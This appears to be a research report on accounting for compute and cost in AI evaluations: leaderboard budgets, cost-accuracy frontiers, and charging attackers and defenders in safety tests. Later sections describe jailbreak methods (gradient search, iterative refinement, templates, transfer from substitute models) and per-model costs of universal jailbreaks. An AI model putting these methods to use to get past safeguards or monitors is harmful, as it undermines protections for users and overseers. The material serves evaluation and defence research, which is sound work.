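optimizing model: 25 × $9.62 ≈ $240

task runs: 5,520 × $0.45 to $0.78 ≈ $2,480 to $4,310

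total: about $2,720 to $4,550

The new scaffold saves $0.33 per task, so it breaks even after about 8,300 to 13,800 tasks. Counting only the optimizing model would give about 730 tasks. Charging the whole search to the 300 test tasks would add $9 to $15 to each, at least 20 times the cost per task of running the finished scaffold. The true total is probably lower, because the figure of 5,520 runs assumes that every proposed change received the broader test, while 12 of 17 did on the paper's other benchmark. The break-even calculation also leaves out the value of the higher success rate.

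To make the comparison fair, Qian and colleagues gave a rival search method 6,720 task runs, more than the maximum for their own. The rival's optimizing model cost only about $81 in total, but its search probably cost at least as much as theirs because it used so many more task runs. They also used separate groups of tasks for proposing changes, choosing between scaffolds and running the final test, so selection shouldn't inflate the final scores.

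One of their experiments suggests that noise can mislead a search. When they ran each task only once during the search, the scaffold they chose for quality scored 75.7% on new tasks, while the one they chose for low cost scored 77.0%. With three runs per task, the scaffold chosen for quality scored higher, as expected, at 81.4% to 79.6%. The result is only suggestive, because the differences are within the variation between repeated tests and the second search used more compute. Repeated runs add to the search cost, but a team that cuts them may choose a version that scored well by luck.

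Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 systems that automate parts of scientific research. Developers released code for 83% of the systems and disclosed how they had selected their results for 67%, but released the random seeds or run records needed to reproduce those results for only 38%. The 67% figure is uncertain because a second reader, working only from abstracts, agreed with the first on just 60% of a sample of ten systems. If readers can't agree on whether a paper discloses its selection method, a general request to "report your search" is probably too vague.

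### Remedies and their limits

**Limiting submissions** reduces the inflation that comes from repeated use of the test. With three versions instead of 100, the average inflation on 400 items falls from 5.0 points to 1.7. Singh and colleagues suggest a limit of three private versions per company at a time, and a ban on withdrawing scores. A company that tests three at a time can still get through thirty in ten rounds, but the ban keeps all thirty scores public, so readers can at least count them. But a limit on submissions doesn't restrict how much a team searches on its own data, so it leaves most of the compute uncounted.

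**A fresh held-out test** is the most direct remedy for inflation. The team fixes its winning version, and the evaluator runs it once on new items. In the example, the best of 100 equally good prompts would then score 80% on average, however long the search had been. Mixing the old results with the new ones would keep part of the inflation. If a model's score is 11 points too high after 3,000 votes and it then receives 2,000 more, a score based on all 5,000 would still be about 6.6 points too high. A test also stops being fresh once teams can adjust their methods to its results, which is one reason ARC Prize hides its final test tasks, as the next section explains.

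Fresh tests can take a lot of work to create. The organisers of the first AlgoPerf competition created variants of their workloads after entrants had fixed their algorithms, and an entry that failed on a variant lost its score for the original workload. Leaving out the variants would have changed the order of only two entries. Kasimbeg and colleagues recommended dropping the variants because of the work involved, but acknowledged that they may have discouraged entrants from tuning too closely to the public workloads. Fresh tests are easier to justify for monitors, since collecting and labelling a few hundred new transcripts takes much less effort than building a new training task.

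**Organiser-run tuning** makes the search part of the test. Each team submits a procedure for finding a prompt instead of a finished prompt, and the organiser runs every team's procedure for the same number of trials. This takes more of the organiser's compute. AlgoPerf's first competition needed about 3,469 machine-hours to score an external-tuning entry and 1,847 to score a self-tuning one. For the 8-billion-parameter monitor, ten trials on 400 items would take only 6.4 × 10^16 FLOPs, so compute should rarely be an obstacle. The harder problem is that a team can still search beforehand for a good procedure or starting prompt. Running the procedure on a kind of harm the team didn't know about in advance would make such preparation less useful.

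**A declared search log** is the only one of these remedies that lets an evaluator charge for work done before submission. It should list every version the team ran, including those it abandoned, with the data, model, tokens and score for each. The evaluator can then add the compute to the method's offline cost F and, if the trials were random, draw an expected-best curve. A fresh test would be more reliable than subtracting a standard correction from the score, because the right correction depends on how similar the versions were.

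Evaluators can use the expected-best curve as a partial check on whether a team left trials out of its log. In 2019, Dodge and Gururangan's team reran the tuning for published models and calculated how much random search they would need to match the reported scores. For one model, they estimated about 18 days on a GPU, which the original paper hadn't mentioned. An evaluator could do the same with a monitor by sampling prompts from the team's declared range. If a team declares five trials but its score on the same items is what the curve predicts for a hundred, it may have searched more than it reported. It may also have had a skilled prompt writer or a lucky draw, so the result would justify asking for the team's full records but wouldn't prove that the log was false.

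## How do cost-aware leaderboards set and enforce their budgets?

Leaderboard organisers can't verify every team's search log, so they need a budget they can measure themselves. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that tests how well AI systems reason, limits how much a system may spend during the test. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard instead plots each agent's accuracy against its cost. Neither ranks safety methods, but a leaderboard for monitors would face many of the same difficulties.

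### ARC Prize's spending cap

ARC Prize's test, ARC-AGI, has three versions. In the first two, a system sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The third version consists of games with no stated rules or goal.

ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* lets a team that wants a verified score spend up to $10,000 at run time, including calls to commercial models. The system must finish within 12 hours. The policy sets no limit on the compute or money used to pretrain the models, and the cap doesn't cover other preparation, such as a search for good prompts. ARC Prize therefore ignores the offline cost F.

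ARC Prize calculates costs from public retail prices, usually per million tokens, so a company gets no discount for using its own model. As prices fall, $10,000 buys more computation each year.

ARC Prize enforces the cap by running the system itself. The team submits a notebook on Kaggle, a machine-learning contest website. The notebook must start with one click, even if most of the computing happens on rented machines elsewhere. ARC Prize checks that the code follows the rules, doesn't log sensitive information and doesn't call unknown services. It then swaps in hidden tasks and runs the notebook using its own accounts. The full solution must be open source. If ARC Prize finds a violation, it may remove the result, announce the removal and permanently bar the team.

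This procedure gives ARC Prize its own bill to check against the cap, but no record of any hidden search.

### Hidden tasks and permitted gaps

ARC Prize keeps some tasks hidden because a system that has prepared for a particular puzzle no longer has to work out its rule. It divides its tasks into public, semi-private and private groups. Anyone can download the public tasks. The semi-private tasks are unpublished, but ARC Prize has to send them to outside companies when it tests their models. It requires those companies not to keep the data but acknowledges that some may still leak over time. Only a few trusted people can see the private tasks, which ARC Prize uses to score the Kaggle contest.

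A team's verified score comes from the semi-private tasks, and ARC Prize accepts it only if it is close enough to the score on the public ones:

| Version | Permitted gap | Expected difference |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 10 points | Public score higher |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3 points | Little difference |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 15 points | Semi-private score higher |

A large gap between the public and semi-private scores can mean that a system was tuned to the public tasks, but it can also arise by chance. ARC-AGI-2 has 120 semi-private tasks. If the public set were the same size and both were random samples, the gap would have a standard error of about 6.5 points for a system with 50% accuracy. Even without tuning, that system would exceed the 3-point limit more than half the time. ARC Prize has matched the difficulty of the two sets, which should reduce the variation, but failing this check is still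 weak evidence of overfitting.

The 15-point limit has the opposite problem, because it can miss a system that has been tuned to the public tasks. Suppose that before any tuning, a system scores 10 points higher on the semi-private tasks than on the public ones. If a team tuned it until its public score rose by 20 points, the public score would be only 10 points higher, which is within the limit. The verified score would still be sound, because it comes from tasks the team hasn't seen.

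### Exceptions and test software

ARC Prize's policy sets the same $10,000 limit for its own tests of commercial models. Yet in September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7% at a cost of about $26,000, 2.6 times the limit. Once a leaderboard makes exceptions, readers can't assume that every system had the same budget, even if there are good reasons to publish a leading model's result whatever it cost.

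Both score and cost also depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the improvement to letting GPT-5.6 keep its earlier reasoning and compress long conversations. These settings also made the model more efficient. ARC Prize now labels results from its standard harness separately from those that use a provider's own context management. A leaderboard for monitors would need similar labels, because a monitor's developer may know settings that the organisers don't.

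### The Kaggle contest fixes the machine

ARC Prize also runs an annual contest on Kaggle, where systems have no internet access and so can't call commercial models. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, contest systems have a compute budget of $50 for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents per task. The $10,000 cap would allow about $83 per task for the same number of tasks, 200 times as much.

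*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,455 teams entered the 2025 contest. The table compares the winner with two versions of a commercial model, one with extra software that repeatedly checks and improves its answers.

| System | ARC-AGI-2 score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| NVARC, contest winner | 24.03% | $0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with refinement software | 54% | $31 |

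The scores are only roughly comparable, because the contest used the private tasks, while verified scores come from the semi-private ones. The refined system cost 155 times as much per task as NVARC, but its total cost of $3,720 for 120 tasks was well within the $10,000 cap.

The contest doesn't count preparation toward the budget either. NVARC built on the previous year's winning entry and made heavy use of synthetic training data. CompressARC, which won a prize for its research paper, does all its training during the test, starting from a random network for each puzzle. It takes about 20 minutes per puzzle on one consumer GPU and scores 4% on ARC-AGI-2. A run-time budget includes all of CompressARC's training but only the part of NVARC's that happens during the test.

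*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports that the 2026 contest limited compute to four L4 GPUs for 12 hours on ARC-AGI-2 and one larger RTX PRO 6000 for nine hours on ARC-AGI-3. Frieder's system used a language model with 176 billion parameters. At 16 bits per parameter, the model would take up 352 gigabytes, but four L4s have 96 gigabytes in total. So the team removed parts of the model, stored much of the rest in 3 bits per parameter and retrained it to recover accuracy. The system scored 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard.

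Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the winner scored 91.25% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks and that four teams passed 85%. The rise from 24% in one year shows how much systems can achieve on a small run-time budget, but not how much preparation they needed. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* requires prize winners to publish their solutions, so later entrants can at least start from the same work.

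### Accuracy-cost frontiers and mixing

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) shows what readers would get for different amounts of money. It covers 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks, which cost about $40,000 in total. The leaderboard's software logs every call to a model, so the costs don't depend on what developers report, but the cache-accounting errors described earlier show that automatic records can also be wrong.

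For each benchmark, they draw a Pareto frontier, the set of systems that no other system beats on both cost and accuracy. On average, fewer than a third of the models reached the frontier, and the most expensive model reached it on only one of the nine benchmarks. In one comparison, two agents differed by two percentage points in accuracy, but one cost $171 to test and the other $1,577.

Which models are on the frontier depends on the unit of cost. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the token frontier in three of eight benchmarks but on the dollar frontier in only one.

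Kapoor and colleagues also count random mixtures of agents. If a user sends each task to agent A with probability p and otherwise to agent B, the expected results are

cost = p × cost_A + (1 − p) × cost_B

accuracy = p × accuracy_A + (1 − p) × accuracy_B

Varying the share of tasks given to each of two agents produces mixtures whose average cost and accuracy lie on a straight line between the two agents. Suppose A scores 60% at $1 per task and B scores 80% at $5. Using each for half the tasks gives 70% at $3. A third agent that scores 66% at $3 would be on the frontier if only single agents counted, but the mixture is more accurate at the same cost.

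These figures are averages. With a strict limit of $4 per task, the user couldn't run B at all, even though the mixture's average cost is below the limit.

### What simple baselines showed

The leaderboard grew out of an earlier criticism of agent research, *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024). The paper compared three complex coding agents with simple alternatives on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. One alternative, called warming, tried again whenever the code failed the example tests supplied with the problem, for up to five attempts, and made the model's output more random each time. Another started with a cheap model and moved to a more expensive one after each failure.

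Warming was about as accurate as the best complex agent. Two of the complex agents cost over 50% more than warming, and the third cost over 50 times more. The agents' developers had credited planning, reflection or debugging for their results, but hadn't tested whether retrying alone would do as well.

This result may not hold for harder problems, and the simple methods needed example tests to tell them when to stop, which a monitor doesn't have when it reads a real transcript. But the criticism still applies to recent work. Ding and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which extra memory and skill modules for web agents rarely beat a plain agent given the same number of tokens. Anyone proposing a complex monitor should compare it with a simple one that has the same budget, such as one that averages several answers from a basic prompt.

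An axis for running cost leaves out one-time costs such as prompt search. In the 2024 paper, Kapoor and colleagues searched for shorter prompts for a question-answering system and cut its running cost by 53% with similar accuracy. The savings covered the cost of the search only after about 1,350 tasks.

### Many steps along the frontier may be noise

In the November 2026 reanalysis, Srinivasan and Menzies tested whether each system on a frontier was really more accurate than the next cheaper one. In 27 of 35 comparisons across seven of the leaderboard's benchmarks, the data couldn't rule out equal accuracy.

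On a set of 48 software tasks, the leading agent cost $170.78. Another agent cost $34.16 and scored 14.6 points lower, a gap of only seven tasks. The statistical test used to compare them counts only the tasks that one agent solved and the other missed. Suppose the leader solved ten tasks that the cheaper agent missed, and the cheaper agent solved three that the leader missed. If the agents were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about 9% of the time.

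The number of tasks limits what any such comparison can show. If two agents disagree on m tasks and the same agent wins every time, the probability of this happening by chance is

2 × (1/2)^m

If two equally good agents disagree on five tasks, the chance that the same agent wins all five is 6.3%. For six tasks it is 3.1%, so a difference needs at least six disagreements to pass the usual 5% threshold. On a benchmark with n tasks, the smallest gap that can pass is 6/n, or 12.5 percentage points for 48 tasks. Correcting for the many pairs of agents on a leaderboard raises the requirement further. On the largest benchmark, with 307 tasks, all four steps along the frontier were statistically significant.

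An agent's lead may be real even when the data can't confirm it. On the 48 software tasks, fewer than 5% of agent pairs had data precise enough to show that the two agents were within 10 points of each other. Nobody has shown that the $34.16 agent is as good as the leader, so a buyer should treat it as a candidate for more testing.

### How rarely papers disclose cost

Ding and colleagues conclude that agent-benchmark papers disclose cost least of all, relying on an audit by Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026). *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* found that none of eight well-known papers introducing agent benchmarks disclosed the cost of running the models. The paper for SWE-bench, a software benchmark, reports the compute used to train one model but not the compute used to test any model.

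The finding that none of the eight papers reported cost depends on a strict definition of cost reporting. AgentBench gives approximate numbers of model calls, but the auditors did not count these because the paper gives no tokens or dollars. The sample is small, a single auditor scored each paper once, and the audit didn't cover later papers that use these benchmarks. The audit is good evidence that influential papers left out cost, but it can't show how common the omission is across the field. Moghadasi and Ghaderi recommend that test software record costs automatically, as the Holistic Agent Leaderboard does.

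### A cap, an axis or a combined score?

**A hard cap** rewards the best performance within the limit and gives no credit for using less. The choice of limit can therefore decide the winner. In the table of ARC-AGI-2 results, NVARC wins with a cap of 42 cents per task, Gemini 3 Pro with a cap of $1, and the version with refinement software with a cap of $83. A cap makes most sense when the limit is real, such as a phone's memory or the longest delay users will accept.

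With **a cost axis**, any system that offers a better trade-off at some budget is on the frontier, as all three systems in the table would be. Readers can choose according to their own budgets, but there may be no single winner, and a small difference due to luck can put a system on the frontier.

**A combined score** always gives a ranking, but the ranking depends on how the formula weighs accuracy against cost. Dividing percentage points by dollars per task gives NVARC 120, Gemini 3 Pro 38 and the refined version 1.7. The same formula would give 1,000 to a nearly useless system that scored 1% at a tenth of a cent per task.

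Other formulas can make a ranking depend on which systems take part. To decide which agents to test next, Srinivasan and Menzies tried a score that measures each agent's distance from an ideal one with the highest accuracy and lowest cost in the group:

distance = √(((1 − a)² + c²) ÷ 2)

Here a is accuracy and c is the logarithm of one plus the cost, each rescaled to run from 0 for the lowest value in the group to 1 for the highest. Suppose three agents score 50%, 70% and 80% and cost $20, $20 and $100. The 70% agent ranks first with a distance of 0.24, compared with 0.71 for the 80% agent. If somebody enters a fourth agent that scores 80% and costs $10,000, the rescaled cost of the $100 agent drops. This cuts that agent's distance to 0.18 and moves it into first place, although neither it nor the 70% agent has changed.

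### What carries over to safety methods

A monitor's false alarms can cost far more than its computation. Monitors X and Y from the section on units cost about $800 and $1,250 per million checks. Suppose X wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, Y flags 0.5%, and each review costs $2 in wages. For a million harmless messages,

X: $800 + 10,000 × $2 = $20,800

Y: $1,250 + 5,000 × $2 = $11,250

X looks cheaper if you count only computation, but Y costs a little over half as much to operate. Adding these two costs makes sense because both are in dollars.

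Missed attacks are harder to include because they have no agreed monetary value. They also vary in severity, which a single accuracy figure doesn't show. Kapoor and colleagues point out that web benchmarks give a score of zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a user's credit card details. For monitors, the most informative chart would probably plot the detection rate for each serious type of harm against the total cost of computation and review. A combined score would need a monetary value for each missed attack, and the value chosen could decide the ranking.

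Mixing also works less well for safety. A company that monitors a random half of its traffic pays half as much for computation and detects half as many attacks on average. This result lies on the straight line between full monitoring and none, but it isn't useful to a company that can't tolerate even one successful attack.

Safety tests also need many more items than most agent benchmarks have. By the 6/n rule, an evaluator needs at least 600 harmful transcripts to show that one monitor detects 1 percentage point more attacks than another, even if every disagreement favours the same monitor. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, finding that many would mean collecting about 6 million conversations from ordinary traffic. Evaluators can build a test set with a higher share of harmful cases, but they should still measure running costs and false alarms on ordinary traffic.

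A spending cap on the evaluation also limits how rare a failure it can rule out. If an agent completes n independent tests without a dangerous failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's runs cost $1.84 each on average. At that price, $10,000 pays for about 5,400 runs, which could at best show that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,800. Lowering the limit to 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 runs and cost about $55,000.

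Evaluators can save money by dropping weak candidates early. Srinivasan and Menzies simulated this on the 48 software tasks by repeatedly removing the less accurate half of the agents and spending the remaining money on the rest. About 80% of the time, this method selected an affordable agent statistically indistinguishable from the best affordable one, at 6.6% of the cost of testing every agent on every task. The simulation assumed that the evaluator knew each task's cost in advance, and the saving was less consistent without that knowledge. For safety methods, the early rounds might contain few or no examples of a rare attack, so an evaluator could drop the only monitor that detects it. Including some of the most serious cases in every round would reduce that risk.

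## Should attackers, defenders and evaluators be charged by the same rule?

Interests conflict in a safety test, unlike on an ordinary leaderboard, where all participants want a good score at a low cost. The developer of a defence wants the defence to look cheap and attacks on it to look expensive, so an error in the cost charged to the attacker has different consequences from an error in the cost charged to the defence.

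### The direction of error

Suppose a company claims that its monitor withstands any attacker who spends less than $1,000, and that running the monitor costs less than $1,000 a month. If the evaluator leaves items out of both bills, each measured cost is at or below the true one:

attack: measured cost above $1,000 → true cost above $1,000

defence: measured cost below $1,000 → true cost unknown

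Undercharging the defence can make the evaluator accept a false claim, while undercharging the attacker can only make it reject a sound one. A sensible default is therefore to charge doubtful items to the defence but not to the attacker.

The default rule depends on the claim. A researcher who announces a new attack that needs little compute has the same incentives as any other developer, and should count all the compute used. Undercounting can also distort a comparison between two defences if the omitted compute is larger for one of them, as it was for the encryption systems that Bernstein and Lange studied.

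Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, estimate the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one attack that works on at least 75% of the harmful requests in a field such as chemistry or cybersecurity. They tested 1,000 random combinations of known techniques on each model and arrived at about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both figures assume that the attacker already has the team's software, so the team offers them as a relative measure, not an absolute price. Leaving out the cost of developing that software is cautious when judging whether Gemini is safe from an attacker with $200, but it exaggerates the danger if readers conclude that any beginner can break Grok for $58.

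The team found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so they give only a minimum cost for finding one. By the 3/n rule from the previous section, 1,000 failures put the success rate below about 0.3%, or one in 330 combinations. If 10,000 had failed, the minimum would be ten times higher, so it partly reflects how much the evaluators spent. The minimum also applies only to the kind of attack they tested. They left out attacks that search repeatedly against the live model because these cost too much to run at scale, but they say such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models. The minimum may therefore make these models look more expensive to break than they are.

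### An attacker who pays nothing

Even if undercharging the attacker is cautious, charging it nothing goes too far, because it would then defeat every defence on paper. The techniques that Timm and colleagues collected can form more than 100 million combinations. Suppose one defence lets a million of them through and another only a hundred. Random search would need about 100 attempts against the first defence and a million against the second. An attacker that isn't charged for the search starts with a working combination in both cases, so the test can't show which defence is stronger.

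The usual reply is to count only attacks that someone could find, which is the idea behind Bernstein and Lange's constructivity. In a practical test, the evaluator could give the attacker all public material and a full description of the defence for free, then charge for any further search.

This still leaves out knowledge that attackers have but haven't published, which can matter a lot. In a study by Timm and colleagues, one experienced tester designed 500 combinations from the same techniques, and 385 of them were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, compared with 63 of the 1,000 random combinations. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the numbers were 231 and 18. The expert's success rate was therefore about 12 times higher on Grok and 26 times higher on Gemini. Charging only for compute would treat the expert's experience as free, which is reasonable if some real attackers have it too.

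### Risk plotted against compute

Researchers usually report how often an attack succeeds within a fixed number of queries. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) instead plot success against cumulative FLOPs. They tested ten models with three types of attack. Gradient search uses the target model's internal calculations, iterative refinement has a second model rewrite the request, and template attacks use ready-made wordings. They gave each attack up to ten attempts at each of 200 harmful requests and repeated every run with ten random seeds.

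For each limit k on the number of attempts, they calculate

R(k) = share of requests on which the attack succeeds within k attempts

C(k) = average FLOPs spent per request, stopping at the first success

A risk-compute curve plots R(k) against C(k). Compute to 50% risk is the smallest C(k) for which R(k) is at least 0.5, and it is infinite if R(k) never reaches 0.5. Suppose each attempt takes 10 TFLOPs (trillion floating-point operations), and an attack succeeds on 30% of requests at the first attempt and another 25% at the second. Only 70% of requests need a second attempt, so the average compute per request is 10 + 0.7 × 10 = 17 TFLOPs. Risk after two attempts is 30% + 25% = 55%, so compute to 50% risk is 17 TFLOPs.

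The table shows the compute needed to reach 50% risk, in TFLOPs, with the success rate after ten attempts in brackets. Tulu 3 appears before and after three successive stages of further training.

| Model | Gradient search | Iterative refinement | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, base | 59.3 (100%) | 11.2 (100%) | 9.2 (100%) |
| Tulu 3 8B, stage 1 | never (31%) | never (42%) | 52.4 (50%) |
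| Tulu 3 8B, stage 2 | 521.2 (52%) | 79.9 (75%) | 40.9 (67%) |
| Tulu 3 8B, stage 3 | 503.6 (54%) | 72.4 (79%) | 25.7 (90%) |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20.0 (99%) | 15.5 (99%) | 8.2 (99%) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 399.7 (73%) | 38.9 (97%) | 22.8 (94%) |
| Qwen3 4B | never (36%) | 31.3 (98%) | 21.2 (86%) |
| Qwen3 4B, safety-trained | 189.0 (67%) | 44.8 (75%) | 24.5 (83%) |

All three attacks reach a 100% success rate on the base version of Tulu 3, so a table of success rates alone would show them as equal. But gradient search uses 6.4 times as much compute as templates to reach 50%.

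Safety training somewhat increased the compute needed to attack Qwen3 4B with templates or iterative refinement, but made the model much easier to attack with gradient search. A defender should focus mostly on the working attack that needs the least compute, because a real attacker can choose which attack to use. The template attack needs the least for every model in the table, and safety training raised the compute it needs against Qwen3 4B by only 16%.

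Some differences between models are less informative than they look. Gradient search needs 20 times as much compute on the larger Qwen2.5 model as on the smaller one. But the larger model has about 15 times as many parameters, so each step would take about 15 times as much arithmetic even if the model were no harder to attack. The fall in the success rate from 99% to 73% is better evidence that the larger model is harder to attack this way. The 50% threshold can also exaggerate small differences. Templates only just reached 50% on stage 1 of Tulu 3, and with slightly less success the entry would have been "never" instead of 52.4.

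Ehghaghi and colleagues acknowledge that none of the three attacks adapts to a particular defence, and no charging rule can correct for leaving out attacks that do. They cite Nasr and colleagues (2025), who tailored attacks to 12 published defences and got past them more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had reported that the defences failed at rates near zero.

### Who pays for the judge?

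After each attempt, a separate model called a judge decides whether the answer was harmful. Ehghaghi and colleagues include its compute in the attacker's total. Their judge has 8 billion parameters, and they give its average input as roughly 2,000 tokens. By their formula, one call takes

2 × (8 × 10^9) × 2,000 = 3.2 × 10^13 FLOPs, or 32 TFLOPs

Every attempt includes a judge call, so no total should be much below 32 TFLOPs. Yet ten totals in the table are lower, and the lowest is 8.2. This may be because the printed length counts characters rather than tokens. The researchers cut the request and answer to at most 2,500 characters before passing them to the judge, and 2,000 characters of English make about 500 tokens, which would take about 8 TFLOPs.

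The paper reports an average total of 59.3 TFLOPs for gradient search on the base version of Tulu 3. This is also hard to reconcile with the formula, which gives at least 168 TFLOPs for a single search step on a model of that size. Requests that succeeded before any search began would lower the average, but the paper doesn't give enough detail to check this.

How the evaluator counts the judge's compute affects the comparison between attacks. Suppose the totals of 59.3 TFLOPs for gradient search and 9.2 for templates each include one judge call. A 250-token answer takes about 4 TFLOPs, which leaves about 5 of the template attack's total for the judge. Without the judge, gradient search would use about 14 times as much compute as templates. With a judge call at the full 32 TFLOPs, it would use 2.4 times as much.

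An evaluator should charge the attacker for the judge if the attack needs it even outside the test. Iterative refinement uses the judge's verdict to write the next request, so the judge is part of the attack. Someone who tries a few templates can read the answers and needs no judge. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2025) follows this rule and counts judges and other helper models when an attack relies on them. A contest on the platform AIcrowd, which scores programs on FLOPs and leftover running time, similarly charges participants for their own code but not for moving data to and from the organisers' software.

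### Searching on a substitute model

Gradient search needs access to a model's parameters, which companies usually keep private. An attacker can instead search on a public model and then try the result on the private one. Ehghaghi and colleagues simulated this with Qwen3 8B as the private model. The transferred attacks succeeded on 15% of requests in one benchmark and 6% in another. Success rose quickly over the first few steps of search on the public model and then levelled off.

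The paper is inconsistent about which substitute the researchers used. Its description of the experiment names an 8-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3, while the results name Qwen2.5 0.5B, which needs a sixteenth of the arithmetic per token. To see how much this matters, take a measure from *TRACE* (2026), a paper on attacks that unfold over several turns of conversation:

cost per success = average cost per request ÷ success rate

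By Ehghaghi and colleagues' formula, ten search steps over 100 tokens take about 131 TFLOPs on the small model and 2,100 on an 8-billion-parameter model. With 15% success, and counting only the search,

small substitute: 131 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 870 TFLOPs per success

large substitute: 2,100 ÷ 0.15 = 14,000 TFLOPs per success

Ten steps of search directly on the target would take 2,100 TFLOPs per request, even if every search succeeded. The small substitute would therefore save the attacker a lot of compute, but the large one would save compute only if direct search succeeded on less than 15% of requests. An evaluator should charge for the compute used on the model where the attacker ran the search. Charging by the size of the target would overstate the compute used by an attacker who searched on a small substitute, and so make the target look safer than it is.

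### Ready-made attacks cost zero FLOPs

The attack that uses the least compute in the risk-compute table has a low total partly because the total covers running its templates but not creating them. Boreiko and colleagues describe this limitation in their own accounting, which also counts FLOPs and would record a table of ready-made jailbreaks as a zero-FLOP attack. Two of the five attacks they tested start from premade prompts or text fragments, so their FLOP counts leave out some of the work needed to develop them. One of those two was the most successful attack in the study.

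Charging nothing for an attack can also make cost-based measures undefined. The *TRACE* paper rates a defence by the ratio of the attacker's cost per success with the defence to the cost per success without it. If a ready-made attack costs nothing in both cases, the ratio is zero divided by zero.

Boreiko and colleagues reply that ready-made material has limited value because developers are likely to patch it in newer models. Timm and colleagues also expect companies to block widely circulated exact prompts, but they found that the underlying mechanisms still work once adapted. Patching newer models also doesn't fix the old copies of public models that people keep using. A fair test could give the attacker the published mechanism for free and charge for adapting it.

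### Charging the discoverer, the user or both

Like a trained monitor, a reusable attack has an offline cost and a marginal cost. For example, a universal jailbreak might cost $278 to find and 5 cents per use, and 1,000 people might eventually use it once each.

| Who pays for discovery | Cost of an attack | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| The first discoverer | $278.05 | Difficulty of the first break |
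| Nobody, since each user pays only for use | $0.05 | Exposure once the attack is public |
| All users equally | $0.33 | Average cost across attackers |

The equal share is the least useful of these figures for a defender, because nobody knows in advance how many people will use an attack, and no attacker actually pays the average. The first attacker pays $278.05 and the others pay 5 cents each. An evaluator should report both figures, which is possible with software such as *AdversariaLLM* that records the search for an attack separately from its use.

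The right charge for a transferred attack depends on what the attacker has already done. Boreiko and colleagues took attacks they had found against one filter, tried them on a second and reported the full search compute for both filters. That is the right charge for someone who attacks only the second filter, but someone who has already broken the first needs almost no extra compute.

An attack stays cheap only until the company blocks it. If the company blocks it within a day, most later users have to pay to adapt it. The company could also measure how much a tester has to spend to get past each patch. If adapting the attack costs a few dollars and a patch takes a week of engineering, the attacker has the advantage even though each attack works only briefly.

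### Is a more expensive attack a better defence?

Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that a defender should aim to make attacks too expensive for realistic attackers, not to achieve perfect robustness. Boreiko and colleagues are more sceptical of defences that only raise the cost. They compared filters that block improbable text by running one attack, adapted to each filter, against Llama 2 7B on 50 harmful requests.

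| Filter | Attack success | Median FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 3.42 × 10^16 |
| Based on counts of word pairs | 62% | 5.17 × 10^16 |
| Based on a language model | 62% | 2.34 × 10^17 |

The attack succeeded equally often against both filters but needed 4.5 times as much compute against the one based on a language model. Boreiko and colleagues say that this filter creates a false sense of robustness, because a researcher with a limited budget may give up before finding the attacks that work.

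Their scepticism seems right here. At 40% of its advertised peak speed, an A100 chip would need about 7 minutes for the search that needs less compute and 31 minutes for the other. An extra 24 minutes wouldn't deter a serious attacker, but an evaluator who stopped after 10 minutes could wrongly conclude that the second filter was much safer. Raising the cost of each attack from $1,000 to $1 million would protect against most people, provided nobody could pay once and share the result.

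### Evaluators who stop too early

The same problem affects tests of dangerous capabilities, which measure what a model could help someone do. The evaluator limits the model's inference compute, the computation it uses while working on a task, and a model that runs out of compute looks incapable. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026), a study led by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), measured the size of this effect. It gave six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, more tokens than usual on five benchmarks and several chances to submit an answer.

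| Benchmark | Usual limit, tokens | New limit, tokens | Average gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

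A single fixed budget can therefore substantially understate capability, but it didn't on the medical benchmark, where the models had stopped improving by the usual limit. The exact sizes of the two large gains are uncertain, because each gain varied between models by almost as much as its average and the mathematics test had only 12 tasks.

Newer models often pulled ahead only at larger budgets. They solved harder tasks and succeeded more consistently, but didn't always use fewer tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found the same pattern when it estimated the length of cyber tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. For the leading models, the estimate was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. The trend across a year of new models was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget, so a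 low token limit can understate both current capability and the speed of progress.

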